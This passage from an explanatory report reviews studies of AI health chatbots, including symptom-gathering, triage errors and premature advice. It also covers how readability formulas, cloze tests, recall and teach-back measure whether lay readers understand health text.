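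The samples also limit what the trials can establish. Kopka's participants averaged about 31 years old, and more than half had a degree. The Oxford group matched its sample to UK demographics, but everyone spoke English and took part through an online research platform. People with low literacy may have been less likely to join either trial, and they would probably find a long reply harder to use.

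### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using those models would do any better. Studies from 2026 give evidence on parts of the problem.

Part of the problem is getting users to say enough. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to an experimental Google chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, and let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four pressed for more information, using either standard questions from medical training or questions the model chose.

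Some participants also reported a diagnosis from a health professional, which the researchers compared with the chatbot's suggestions. They counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five. The four versions that asked for more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Versions that used standard medical questions were correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations.

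This is strong evidence, from people with real symptoms, that chatbots can reduce how much information is lost when users describe their symptoms. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it. A user who receives five possible diagnoses faces the same kind of choice that Bean and colleagues' participants handled badly.

People may not mind the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eight of ten participants preferred a prototype that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. The sample is small and participants only reported a preference, but the result is some evidence against the idea that users simply want the fastest answer.

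Current models often give advice before they have learned enough about the patient. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use *preformulation gap* to mean the distance between a patient's vague or misleading complaint and a description that a clinician could act on. In July 2026 they told ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." It replied with possible causes, advice about fluids and bland food, a list of warning signs and, at the end, four questions, including one about major medical conditions.

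Suppose the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Vomiting could then be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The question at the end of the reply might bring this out, but only if the person reads that far. Someone who feels ill and closes the chat after seeing the advice about toast and bananas will never mention the insulin. Failing to take in the whole reply therefore also keeps the user from giving the AI the decisive fact.

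Hua and colleagues then tested three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four scripted cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The other three were replies to a patient who wrote "chest hurt," and all of them began with emergency warnings. The models were more likely to give premature advice when the complaint sounded harmless.

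The researchers repeated the test with a short instruction telling the models to ask, before giving advice, the questions most likely to change the urgency of the case. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies opened with self-care. The questions themselves improved less. Only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction. The experiment shows that the order of advice and questions is easy to change, but it can't establish how often patients would be misled, because no human users took part and each model ran each script only once per condition.

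Other tests of newer systems measure whether the advice itself was correct. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health version of ChatGPT on 60 written cases. According to a summary by Hua and colleagues, the chatbot advised waiting 24 to 48 hours for an evaluation in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its recommendation, mostly toward less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that such failures depend partly on how researchers pose the question, so the rate in a structured test may not hold in ordinary conversations.

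*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers classed 33% to 48% of the conversations about symptoms or the care of a condition as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. The high-risk share rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Some of the rise may have occurred because people brought more serious problems to the later models. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a newer model will automatically give safer advice.

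A later trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison. In *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Huazhong University of Science and Technology randomly assigned lay people to use either a chatbot built on a language model or a conventional internet search. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. One of its main questions is whether the model helped people identify common diseases more accurately, so its results would help show whether the Oxford control group's advantage over chatbot users also appears elsewhere.

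## What do readability formulas measure?

Researchers who want to know whether lay users could follow an AI answer often use a readability formula to estimate the school grade needed to read it, instead of testing anyone. They do this because software can calculate the grade in a second from the text alone, while trials like the Oxford group's take months and need hundreds of people. Two of the formulas they use most are Flesch-Kincaid and SMOG.

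### Two ways to calculate a grade

Flesch-Kincaid combines two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Adding five words to the average sentence raises the grade by about two, and so does adding a syllable to one word in six.

McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, wanted a formula that people could work out by hand in about nine minutes. The user picks 30 sentences, ten each from near the beginning, middle and end of a text, and counts the words of three or more syllables:

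grade = 3 + √(long words in 30 sentences)

A sample of 30 sentences with 49 long words scores at grade 10. The formula doesn't count sentence length directly, but longer sentences can still raise the grade because they have room for more long words.

McLaughlin argued that long words tend to have precise meanings that take more effort to work out, and that long sentences strain memory because the reader has to hold several parts in mind before combining them. These are plausible reasons for the counts to correlate with difficulty. However, the formulas' constants come from regression, a statistical method for finding the equation that best predicts one measurement from others. The meaning of a grade therefore depends on who took the reading tests used to fit the formula and what they had to do to pass.

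### Sailors, schoolchildren and two pass marks

Flesch-Kincaid comes from a project for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel, mostly recent high school graduates. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave their reading grade, and then a *cloze test* on nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. Every fifth word of a passage was missing, and the reader had to supply the exact word.

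Kincaid and colleagues gave each passage the grade at which half of the readers correctly filled in at least 35% of the blanks in a cloze test. Guessing the exact word is hard, and earlier research had equated a cloze score of 35–40% with 75% on multiple-choice questions. A Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8 thus means roughly that only half of the people who read at an eighth-grade level would reach the 35% standard.

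The researchers then fitted the equation to the 18 measured grades. They describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade, but the new formula missed by more than one grade on 13 of the 18 passages, and by about two on average. It put a passage on fiber rope at grade 11.8, while the tests had put it at 16.1, and a passage on when to salute at 9.3 instead of 5.8. Sailors presumably found the saluting passage easier than the formula predicted because they already knew a good deal about the subject.

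McLaughlin fitted SMOG to 390 passages from a set of American reading lessons for schoolchildren. The publisher's tables listed the average reading grade of children who answered a given number of questions correctly. McLaughlin used the grade of those who got every question right, considering this more meaningful than a pass mark of 50% or 75%. The formula was accurate to within 1.5 grades about two thirds of the time.

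The tables may not have been reliable. Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018), in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*, describe a later interview in which William McCall, one of the creators of the lessons, said that the data behind the grades had been neither extensive nor checked for reliability. McLaughlin knew that others had criticized the lessons but thought they were the best standard available.

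SMOG usually gives higher grades because it has the higher pass mark. *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas* (Mac, Ayre and colleagues, 2022) compared hand-calculated scores from both formulas for ten web pages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The SMOG score was higher on every page, by about two grades on average.

The choice of software can matter even more. Mac and colleagues also ran a page on risk factors for diabetes through several online calculators, using a third formula, the Automated Readability Index. One calculator gave grade 7.0 and another 19.9. The grades were much closer after the researchers prepared the pages, for example by removing incomplete sentences, but for half of the pages this meant cutting more than a fifth of the text. Chatbot answers often contain many headings and bullet points, so their grades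 may depend heavily on where the software marks the end of a sentence.

### "Your nodes are positive"

A doctor who says this after cancer surgery means that the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. The sentence has four words and six syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is:

0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × (6 / 4) − 15.59 = 1.56 + 17.70 − 15.59 = 3.67

By this measure, a fourth grader could read it. "Positive" is the only long word, so 30 such sentences would contain 30 long words, and SMOG would give a grade of 3 + √30, or about 8.5. Both formulas use the same arithmetic on longer passages, where they work better.

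When Gotlieb and colleagues asked adults at the Minnesota State Fair about this sentence, 67% knew it meant the cancer had spread. The others answered that the patient was clear of cancer, that the cancer had not spread, or that they didn't know. The published results combine these answers, so up to a third may have taken the sentence as good news. In an older British survey that they cite, only 43% understood the phrase. "Your nodes are negative" means the opposite but also scores 3.67.

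"Positive" is a familiar word with a technical sense, which readers may miss because they recognize the word. *The TouCAN Codebook* (2025), a guide to classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, treats this as a separate problem from technical jargon. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* (2026) cites evidence that patients misunderstand medical terms even when they report knowing them. At the state fair, only 2% of people knew that an "occult infection" is a hidden one, and more people thought it had something to do with a curse.

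Short jargon can also get a low grade level. "Have you been febrile?" scores 0.7 and "Have you had a fever?" scores 0.5, so they are almost equally easy by the formula, but only 9% of the people surveyed knew what "febrile" meant.

The formulas also don't measure what a reader needs to know beforehand. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, give the example of "HbA1c", a measure used in diabetes care. Many people don't know this short term, and "long-term blood sugar" is clearer, though longer. Explaining a term usually lengthens the sentence, so an explanation that helps the reader can raise the grade level.

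A Flesch-Kincaid grade doesn't depend on the order of the sentences, so a chatbot could move an urgent warning from the first line of a reply to the last and get the same score. Numbers affect the grade only through their syllables, so "Take two tablets" has the same grade as "Take ten tablets". The grade also doesn't reflect the multiplication a reader has to do to use the acetaminophen reply safely.

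### A period in place of a comma

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Take one more tablet at noon if the pain comes back, but not if you have taken a cold remedy." The sentence has 20 words and 24 syllables, which gives a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.4. Replacing the comma with a period makes two sentences that average ten words each, and the grade falls to 2.5, although the words are the same. But someone who stops reading at the period now has what looks like a complete instruction, without the exception.

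Kincaid and colleagues noted that if a formula includes sentence length, a writer can improve a text's score just by cutting sentences in two. They kept sentence length anyway because it made their predictions for Navy manuals considerably more accurate.

Later evidence suggests the formula gives sentence length too much weight. Cunningham and colleagues refitted it to an older set of cloze tests, in which about 2,600 school students read 330 passages. The weight on syllables per word fell from 11.8 to 9.6, and the weight on words per sentence fell from 0.39 to 0.16. With the new weights, the period in the example would lower the grade by 1.6 instead of 3.9. A single weight may not suit every text, since Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues (2022) found that the relationship between sentence length and comprehension varied with the text's grade and subject.

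### The sixth-grade target

The American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend writing patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level. Krenn and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified such materials. Every study used at least one readability formula; 23 used Flesch-Kincaid and 17 used SMOG.

Most of the studies gave the model a target grade, usually between the fifth and the eighth. GPT-4 reached a sixth-grade target in 8 of 12 attempts and a fifth-grade target in 2 of 7. Current models would probably do better, especially if they could calculate the grade of a draft and revise it.

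The target doesn't specify a formula, so its strictness depends on which one is used. Australian guidelines recommend grade 8 or lower, and *Online Plain Language Tool and Health Information Quality* (2024), an Australian trial, measured this with SMOG. If SMOG also scores easier text about two grades higher than Flesch-Kincaid does, the Australian target is about as strict as a sixth-grade target on Flesch-Kincaid.

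In one of the studies that Krenn and colleagues reviewed, GPT-3.5 with a more specific prompt improved the grades about as much as GPT-4. The prompt named the readability measures and told the model to shorten sentences, simplify words and preserve the meaning. These instructions make the grade weaker evidence that the text has become easier, because the model can lower the grade just by splitting sentences.

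None of the 31 studies tested whether lay people understood the simplified text. Four compared readability with experts' judgments of how understandable the text was. Across the models in these four, readability improved in 24 of 25 analyses, but experts judged the text understandable in only 5 of 16. Experts can misjudge lay readers, so patients may still have understood the text. However, Guo and colleagues found that readers had more trouble understanding summaries with better readability scores.

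Researchers also use the formulas to compare AI writing with human writing. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models write very short summaries of biomedical papers. The models' average Flesch-Kincaid grades ranged from 18 to 24, compared with 15 for summaries by researchers and 16 for the papers' own abstracts. The model with the highest grade averaged 38 words per sentence, while the researchers averaged 22. That difference accounts for about 6 of the 8.5 grades between them. The models' summaries may well have been harder to read, but Lyu and Ke didn't test them on readers, and the grades mainly reflect the long sentences.

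### Grades, ratings and eye movements

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) tested eight readability formulas against people's ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. People had rated each summary for reading ease from 1 to 5. The study measured agreement between the formulas' scores and these ratings as a correlation, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

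| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Dale-Chall, the best formula | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest language model | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the best language model | 0.56 |

Dale-Chall counts unfamiliar words instead of syllables, which may be why it did better. All five language models that Cachola and colleagues tried beat all eight formulas. The researchers instructed the models not to use readability formulas and to consider whether a text required expert knowledge.

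One summary of a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome explained that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease." People rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 on average, and the language models rated it 4 or 4.5, but it scored at college level on Flesch-Kincaid. A summary for children about an attempt to generate electricity with artificial leaves scored grade 16.5 on the formula, though the best model rated it 4 out of 5. A medical abstract full of terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored grade 10.0, and the same model rated it 1 out of 5.

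These results only moderately favor language models as judges. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. Cachola and colleagues also tried three prompts and reported the best one on the same 60 summaries, which may slightly overstate the models' performance. The ratings are evidence only of perceived understanding, because nobody tested what the raters had understood.

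Language models did much worse when tested against readers' eye movements. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from newspaper articles. Each person read some paragraphs in the original and others in a version that language teachers had simplified. The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they went back. They then checked whether the change in a paragraph's readability score predicted how much easier the simplified version was to read.

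The formulas predicted this poorly, and so did two commercial tools and six language models, including GPT-5. Simple properties of the words mostly did better, such as their length, how common they are and how predictable each one is from the words before it.

The two studies test a judge on different tasks. Cachola and colleagues compared summaries of different papers, some much more technical than others, and a language model can recognize a technical subject. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared two versions of the same paragraph, which is closer to what a developer does when checking a model's rewrite of an answer. The teachers' changes affected reading time by only about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for others, so there was less of a difference for any method to predict. Eye movements also measure how easily people read, not how well they understand. A patient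 could read "Your nodes are positive" quickly, without going back, and still misunderstand it.

### When a grade is useful

The formulas predict comprehension better when texts differ widely in difficulty. On the 330 passages that Cunningham and colleagues used, which ranged from first-grade to university texts, the correlation between Flesch-Kincaid grades and cloze scores was −0.76. It is negative because readers filled in fewer blanks in passages with higher grades. Within each band of school grades, such as 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, the correlation was much weaker, between −0.42 and −0.54. This may help explain the poor results on science summaries, which probably covered a narrower range of difficulty.

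Even the cloze scores may miss part of comprehension. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which people did about as well on cloze tests after researchers shuffled the sentences. That suggests the tests measured little beyond how well people understood single sentences. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that shuffling may instead have hurt readers who knew little about the subject and helped those who knew more, leaving the average unchanged.

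SMOG also has some support from a reading test. McLaughlin asked 64 university students to read eight magazine passages and recall everything they could. The more long words a passage had, the fewer main ideas the students recalled per minute of reading, without exception. Eight passages are not many, but the students had to show what they remembered, and most studies of AI text have not required that much.

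Developers could also use formulas to grade every answer a chatbot gives in a day at little cost, and the same software would give the same text the same grade tomorrow. That makes formulas useful for finding replies that read like journal articles, but much less useful for choosing between a reply at grade 7 and another at grade 8, since that difference is smaller than the formulas' usual error. A very high grade is a good reason for someone to look at a reply, though the reply may be as readable as the summary about artificial leaves.

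## How can a reader's understanding be tested?

A readability formula can flag a difficult reply, but researchers have to give people a task after they read it to find out whether they understood it. They can ask people to fill in missing words, choose among answers, write down what they remember, explain the text or act on it. Health researchers have used all of these methods, and a study of prescription labels shows how much the result can depend on the choice of method.

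### "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily"

Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues (2006) interviewed 395 English-speaking adults at three American clinics that served mostly low-income patients. They showed each patient bottles of five common medicines and asked, "How would you take this medicine?" According to Lin's *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (2007), three physicians who knew nothing about the patients marked each answer as correct only if it got the dose, timing and duration right. The physicians disagreed about 147 of the 1,975 answers, and five other professionals settled those by majority vote.

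Patients got 19% of the answers about medicine labels wrong, but 46% of patients misunderstood at least one label, according to California Healthline's *Patient Safety*. About half of the wrong answers concerned the dose, such as a tablespoon of a child's antibiotic instead of a teaspoon. Only 3% of the wrong answers came from people who said they could not read.

The researchers then further tested one instruction, from the label for the cough medicine guaifenesin: "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* describes how patients used candy to count out the pills for a day, which should have come to four. The table combines figures from California Healthline and MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*.

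| Literacy level | Patients | Misunderstood at least one of five labels | Counted out the right number of pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (sixth grade or below) | 75 | 63% | 35% |
| Marginal (seventh to eighth grade) | 114 | 51% | 63% |
| Adequate (ninth grade or above) | 206 | 38% | 80% |

Overall, 84% of patients stated the guaifenesin instruction correctly. In the low-literacy group 71% did, twice as many as could count out the pills. Those percentages correspond to 53 and 26 of the 75 patients, so at least 27 people, about half of those who stated the instruction correctly, could not turn it into a day's pills. (Lin reports that the researchers asked only people who had stated the instruction correctly to count, so the percentages in the last column seem to treat everyone else as having failed.)

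Patients who stated the instruction may only have found it on the bottle and read it out, whereas counting the pills required them to apply it. The most common mistake was to take two pills a day, according to Davis's coauthor Michael Wolf in Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006). Wolf blamed awkward wording, since these patients could presumably add the two doses together. The published study more cautiously noted that the task may have tested numeracy more than reading.

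A later comparison supports Wolf. At a workshop recorded in National Academies Press' *Standardizing medication labels*, Davis compared three versions of an instruction for glyburide, a diabetes drug. Among people with low literacy, 33% understood "Take 2 tablets by mouth twice daily" and 76% understood "Take 2 pills in the morning and 2 pills in the evening." Among people with high literacy, 71% understood the first and 92% the second. Both versions require the reader to add two and two, so arithmetic can't explain most of the difference. The version that more people understood also had the higher reading grade, seventh instead of sixth.

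A small trial of similar wording had less encouraging results. The systematic review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* reports that McManus and colleagues (2018) gave 76 hospital patients either standard or reworded labels for five drugs. Patients said how many tablets they would take at a time and per day, then sorted the drugs into a box whose compartments covered 24 hours. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how the two groups spread their medicines over the day. Filling the box is a harder test than counting pills for one label because people have to combine several instructions into a schedule, much as someone taking acetaminophen with a cold remedy does.

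Other researchers have combined spoken questions with demonstrations. In *Relationship Between Medication Literacy and Frailty in Elderly Inpatients*, a Chinese study of 280 people with heart disease, 56% could say how many times a day to inject a medicine, and 44% could mark the right amount on a syringe. In *Level of medication self-management capacity among patients on ambulatory care*, a study of 387 patients at a Tanzanian hospital, 43% counted or measured out the right dose, but only 26% could explain when to take the next one and for how long. Doing is therefore not always harder than explaining. However, the questions and demonstrations in each study covered different facts. Davis and colleagues tested the same instruction both ways, so their result is better evidence of a gap between stating and doing.

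Tasks like these come closest to measuring what matters, but they are still staged. Davis and colleagues did not check how patients took their medicines at home, where they might ask a relative or repeat what they did last time.

### Missing words, multiple choice and free recall

Demonstrations need an interviewer and props, and written tests are cheaper. One kind is the cloze test, in which Kincaid's sailors filled in missing words. Deleting every fifth word from the earlier reply about acetaminophen gives:

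> Take two 500 mg ____ every four to six ____ as needed. Do not ____ more than 4,000 mg ____ 24 hours from all ____ medicines together.

The missing words are "tablets," "hours," "take," "in" and "your." Most fluent readers could fill in nearly all of them without noticing that two tablets every four hours adds up to an overdose. Scorers usually accept only the exact word, so a reader who wrote "pills" for "tablets" would lose a point despite understanding the sentence. If the deletions started two words earlier, the blanks would include "500" and "4,000," which only a reader who already knew the drug could supply. Cloze tests are quick to make and useful for ranking long passages by difficulty. They mostly measure whether a reader can follow the sentences, so they are a poor measure of whether the reader can draw inferences from the text or apply it.

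Multiple-choice questions can test almost any level of understanding, depending on what they ask. A reader who still has the reply on the screen can answer "What is the most you can take in 24 hours?" by finding "24 hours" and copying the number beside it. Without the text, the same question tests recall. An inference question might say that Sam has taken two tablets at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., and ask whether Sam can take more at midnight, 2 a.m. or 8 a.m. the next day. Choosing midnight shows that the reader followed the four-hour rule but missed the daily limit.

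Software can score multiple-choice answers instantly, but the people who write the options have to anticipate how readers will go wrong. Some of Davis's patients thought the icon on a label reading "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" showed a person who had swallowed a nickel, and another saw a ghost. Few test writers would think of offering those choices. A sensible approach is to interview some readers with open questions first and use their mistakes as the wrong options.

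Free recall has no options at all. People put the text away and write or say everything they remember, as McLaughlin's students did with magazine passages. A scorer divides the text into separate ideas and counts how many appear in each person's account, usually accepting paraphrases. The acetaminophen reply contains roughly six:

- take two tablets at a time
- each tablet is 500 mg
- wait four to six hours between doses
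- take them only as needed
- stay within 4,000 mg in 24 hours
- count all medicines toward that limit

Someone who recalls every idea except the last gets 83%, but may still take a cold remedy on top of the maximum dose. Scorers can give important ideas more weight, or require certain ideas for a pass. Even then, they can't tell whether the person forgot the last idea, never understood it or thought it too obvious to mention. A follow-up question can help settle that. Free recall shows that someone can remember a text and, if they use their own words, restate it, but it doesn't show that they could apply it.

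### Teach-back

Teach-back is similar to an interview with follow-up questions. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a loop. A nurse or doctor explains something, asks the patient to explain it back in their own words, corrects any misunderstanding, and checks again until the patient gets it right. For a practical skill, such as filling a syringe, the patient can demonstrate it instead, which health workers call "show-back."

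A test of understanding needs the patient's own words, because people can repeat an instruction perfectly without understanding it. Wolf found a pharmacist's log from the 1890s in which a customer read "Shake well" aloud from a bottle and asked, "Does that mean I shake myself?" Wolf warned that asking patients to repeat instructions might not prevent mistakes, since many could repeat "two tablets twice daily" and then count out the wrong number. Even a paraphrase, such as "two pills, two times a day," might hide the same error. Asking patients to show what they will take tomorrow would probably reveal it.

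Teach-back also changes the understanding it measures, because the professional corrects mistakes along the way. In one study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 86% of 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease used an inhaler correctly after one round, and all of them did after a second. The final result shows that the teaching worked. To measure how clear the original explanation was, researchers would have to score each patient's first attempt, before anyone corrected it. The same would be true if a chatbot asked the questions.

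Doctors seem to use teach-back much less than they think. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that medical residents in one study believed they used it 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. For *Closing the loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits between 38 physicians at a San Francisco public hospital and 74 diabetes patients with low health literacy. The physicians checked whether patients recalled or understood a new idea in 12 of 61 visits, and for 15 of the 124 new ideas they introduced.

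Patients whose physicians checked their understanding were more likely to have relatively good blood-sugar control. Their odds were about nine times those of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 75), and about 15 times after the researchers adjusted for other differences (2 to 111). These intervals are so wide that the size of the association is very uncertain. The researchers only observed the visits, so the checking may not explain the better control. Physicians who check understanding may be better at treating diabetes in other ways, or they may have more time for questions when a patient is already doing well.

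Later reviews are mostly positive, but many of the studies behind them are weak. Talevski and colleagues judged teach-back effective in 19 of 20 studies, but rated only four as methodologically strong and rated seven as weak. The outcomes ranged from knowledge of discharge instructions to happiness, so the 19 positive studies did not all test the same effect. In one weak study of people with diabetes, adding teach-back to an education program improved recall immediately afterward, but the advantage had disappeared two weeks later. *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, a review of studies in people with chronic disease, also found limited evidence that patients retained what they learned.

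The evidence is less consistent for later outcomes such as hospital readmission. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, mostly of heart failure. Knowledge and self-care improved fairly consistently, but readmissions did not always fall, and heart failure can worsen even when a patient understands every instruction. In one study, patients retained more information, but 30-day readmissions did not fall significantly. Another reported a 37% drop, but this followed the introduction of a broader care plan that included teach-back.

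The evidence is stronger for dosing, which a person controls more directly. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine randomized trials, three of them on children's medicines. In one, 5% of caregivers who received the intervention gave a daily medicine at a dose more than 20% off, compared with 48% of the others. In a second, 71% of parents could identify a safe dose of a liquid painkiller two or three days after an emergency visit, compared with 45% after standard care. In the third, 30% made any dosing error at home, compared with 54% in the other group. The errors in that trial were mostly small, since the average dose was off by 1.0% and 3.3% in the two groups.

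Şenol and colleagues rated this evidence on dosing as moderately certain and the evidence on caregivers' knowledge as less certain. In all three trials, families also received other help, such as plain-language instructions, pictures or a dosing syringe. In another trial, adding teach-back to visual instructions did not significantly improve the amount of toothpaste that caregivers put on a child's brush. In a small diabetes trial, families who received teach-back did much better than those who received routine education, but about as well as those who received multimedia lessons. The reviews therefore support programs that include teach-back, especially for medicines, but they don't show how much the checking itself contributes. This uncertainty matters less when teach-back is used as a test, because a patient's first explanation can reveal a misunderstanding whether or not correcting it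 has lasting effects.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People can answer a question about a text correctly without understanding the text, for example because they already knew the answer. Davis and colleagues did not check whether their patients had taken any of the five medicines before, and someone who had already given amoxicillin to a child might have answered correctly without understanding the label. Researchers usually address this by asking the same questions of similar people who have not read the text. If 80% answer correctly after reading and 65% without reading, the text has made a difference of only 15 percentage points. Researchers can also question the same people before and after reading, but people who have seen the questions may then read the text looking for the answers.

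Some readers find the answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. For example, a leaflet for an invented drug might read, "Zorvel induces mild natriuresis." A reader asked what Zorvel induces can answer "mild natriuresis" without knowing that it means losing more salt in the urine. A better question would use different words from the text or ask about a consequence of what it says.

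Memory can raise or lower a reader's score on a comprehension test. A person may understand a reply but forget a number in it an hour later, or memorize a sentence that means nothing to them. Researchers can separate memory from understanding by asking a question first from memory and then again with the text available. A reader who fails the first time but succeeds the second had probably forgotten the answer, while one who fails both times probably didn't understand the text or couldn't find the relevant part. Chatbot users can often scroll back to a reply, so testing with the text in view is closer to how many of them would use it. Recall matters more when someone has to act away from the screen, such as in a pharmacy or while caring for a sick child.

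The score can also depend on abilities unrelated to the wording. In an editorial described in MDedge's *Low literacy limits label comprehension*, Schillinger noted that Davis and colleagues had not accounted for patients' cognitive function or eyesight. Poor eyesight could have caused some of the errors that looked like effects of low literacy, and the remedy for those errors would be larger print instead of simpler words. Schillinger thought the main conclusion still held, since a patient who can't make out a label can't follow it.

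Guessing is the one problem with a standard formula. Suppose 100 people answer a question with four options, and 60 of them know the answer. The other 40 choose at random, and about ten of them get lucky, which brings the score to 70%. The correction works backward from the score:

share who knew = (score − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% on true-or-false questions to 40%, because chance alone gives 50%. Participants in the Oxford trial chose the right service from five options 43% of the time, which corrects to about 29%. The correction also affects comparisons. If the scores on two versions of a four-option test are 60% and 70%, the corrected scores are 47% and 60%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 13.

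The correction assumes that people either know the answer or choose blindly among all the options, and often they do neither. Someone who can rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time, so the corrected score will still be too high. Firm misconceptions make the corrected score too low. A question might ask whether "Your nodes are positive" is good or bad news. If 67% of people know that it is bad and the other 33% are sure that it is good, nobody is guessing and the raw score is accurate, but the correction would reduce it to 34%.

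Offering "I don't know" as an option discourages some guessing and helps distinguish people who are unsure from those who are confidently wrong. This matters because an unsure person may ask a pharmacist. Open questions and demonstrations prevent most lucky guesses, since few people will count out exactly four pills by chance. None of these measures helps if online participants have a chatbot answer for them.

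### Tests of people and checklists for texts

Some instruments whose descriptions mention "health literacy" or "understandability" measure either a person's general skill or the features of a document, rather than whether anyone understood a particular text.

| Instrument | What receives the score | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| REALM (Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine) | A person | The person reads 66 medical words aloud, and the tester counts correct pronunciations |
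| TOFHLA (Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults) | A person | The person chooses missing words in health passages and answers questions about numbers on items such as prescription labels |
| Newest Vital Sign | A person | The person answers six questions about an ice cream nutrition label |
| PEMAT (Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool) | A text or video | A rater checks a list of features and calculates separate percentages for understandability and actionability |
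| CDC Clear Communication Index | A text | A rater scores up to 20 items, with 90 out of 100 as the usual target |

The three tests of people measure different skills. REALM, which Davis helped develop, only requires people to pronounce words, so the customer who read "Shake well" aloud might have passed a similar test. It is quick, and its scores correlate with those of broader reading tests, so it could sort Davis's patients into three groups. TOFHLA is partly a cloze test in which people choose each missing word from a list. The Newest Vital Sign requires calculation, such as working out how many calories are in the whole container, which is closer to the reasoning needed to follow a medicine label.

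A high score on a literacy test doesn't show that a person understood a chatbot's reply, but researchers need literacy scores to interpret the results of tests that do. About two thirds of the 395 patients counted out the right number of guaifenesin pills. Without the literacy scores, researchers would not have seen that the figure was 80% in one group and 35% in another. A company that tested its chatbot on university students could get a good average and learn almost nothing about people with low literacy.

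PEMAT and the CDC index, in contrast, don't require testing any readers. A trained rater using PEMAT marks whether a document has features such as everyday language, a clear purpose and explicit steps. The score is the percentage of applicable items the document satisfies, so 12 out of 15 gives 80%. These checklists cover much that readability formulas miss. For example, one PEMAT item is that the material doesn't make readers do calculations. The acetaminophen reply should fail that item, but it will only fail if the rater notices that it requires multiplication.

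Checklists are therefore useful for finding faults before a test and for explaining poor results afterward. But like physicians' rubrics, they still depend on a rater predicting what readers will find clear. Davis and colleagues found that 16% of the patients they tested did not understand the warning label "Take with food," although it is written at a first-grade level and a rater would probably not fault its wording.

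## Does rewriting by AI improve tested understanding?

Davis's diabetes instruction became much easier to follow once it specified morning and evening. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to reword a text they find hard, such as a lab report or a lease. To test whether this helps, researchers randomly assign people to read either the original or the AI's version, then ask both groups the same questions.

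### Google's trial of 31 texts

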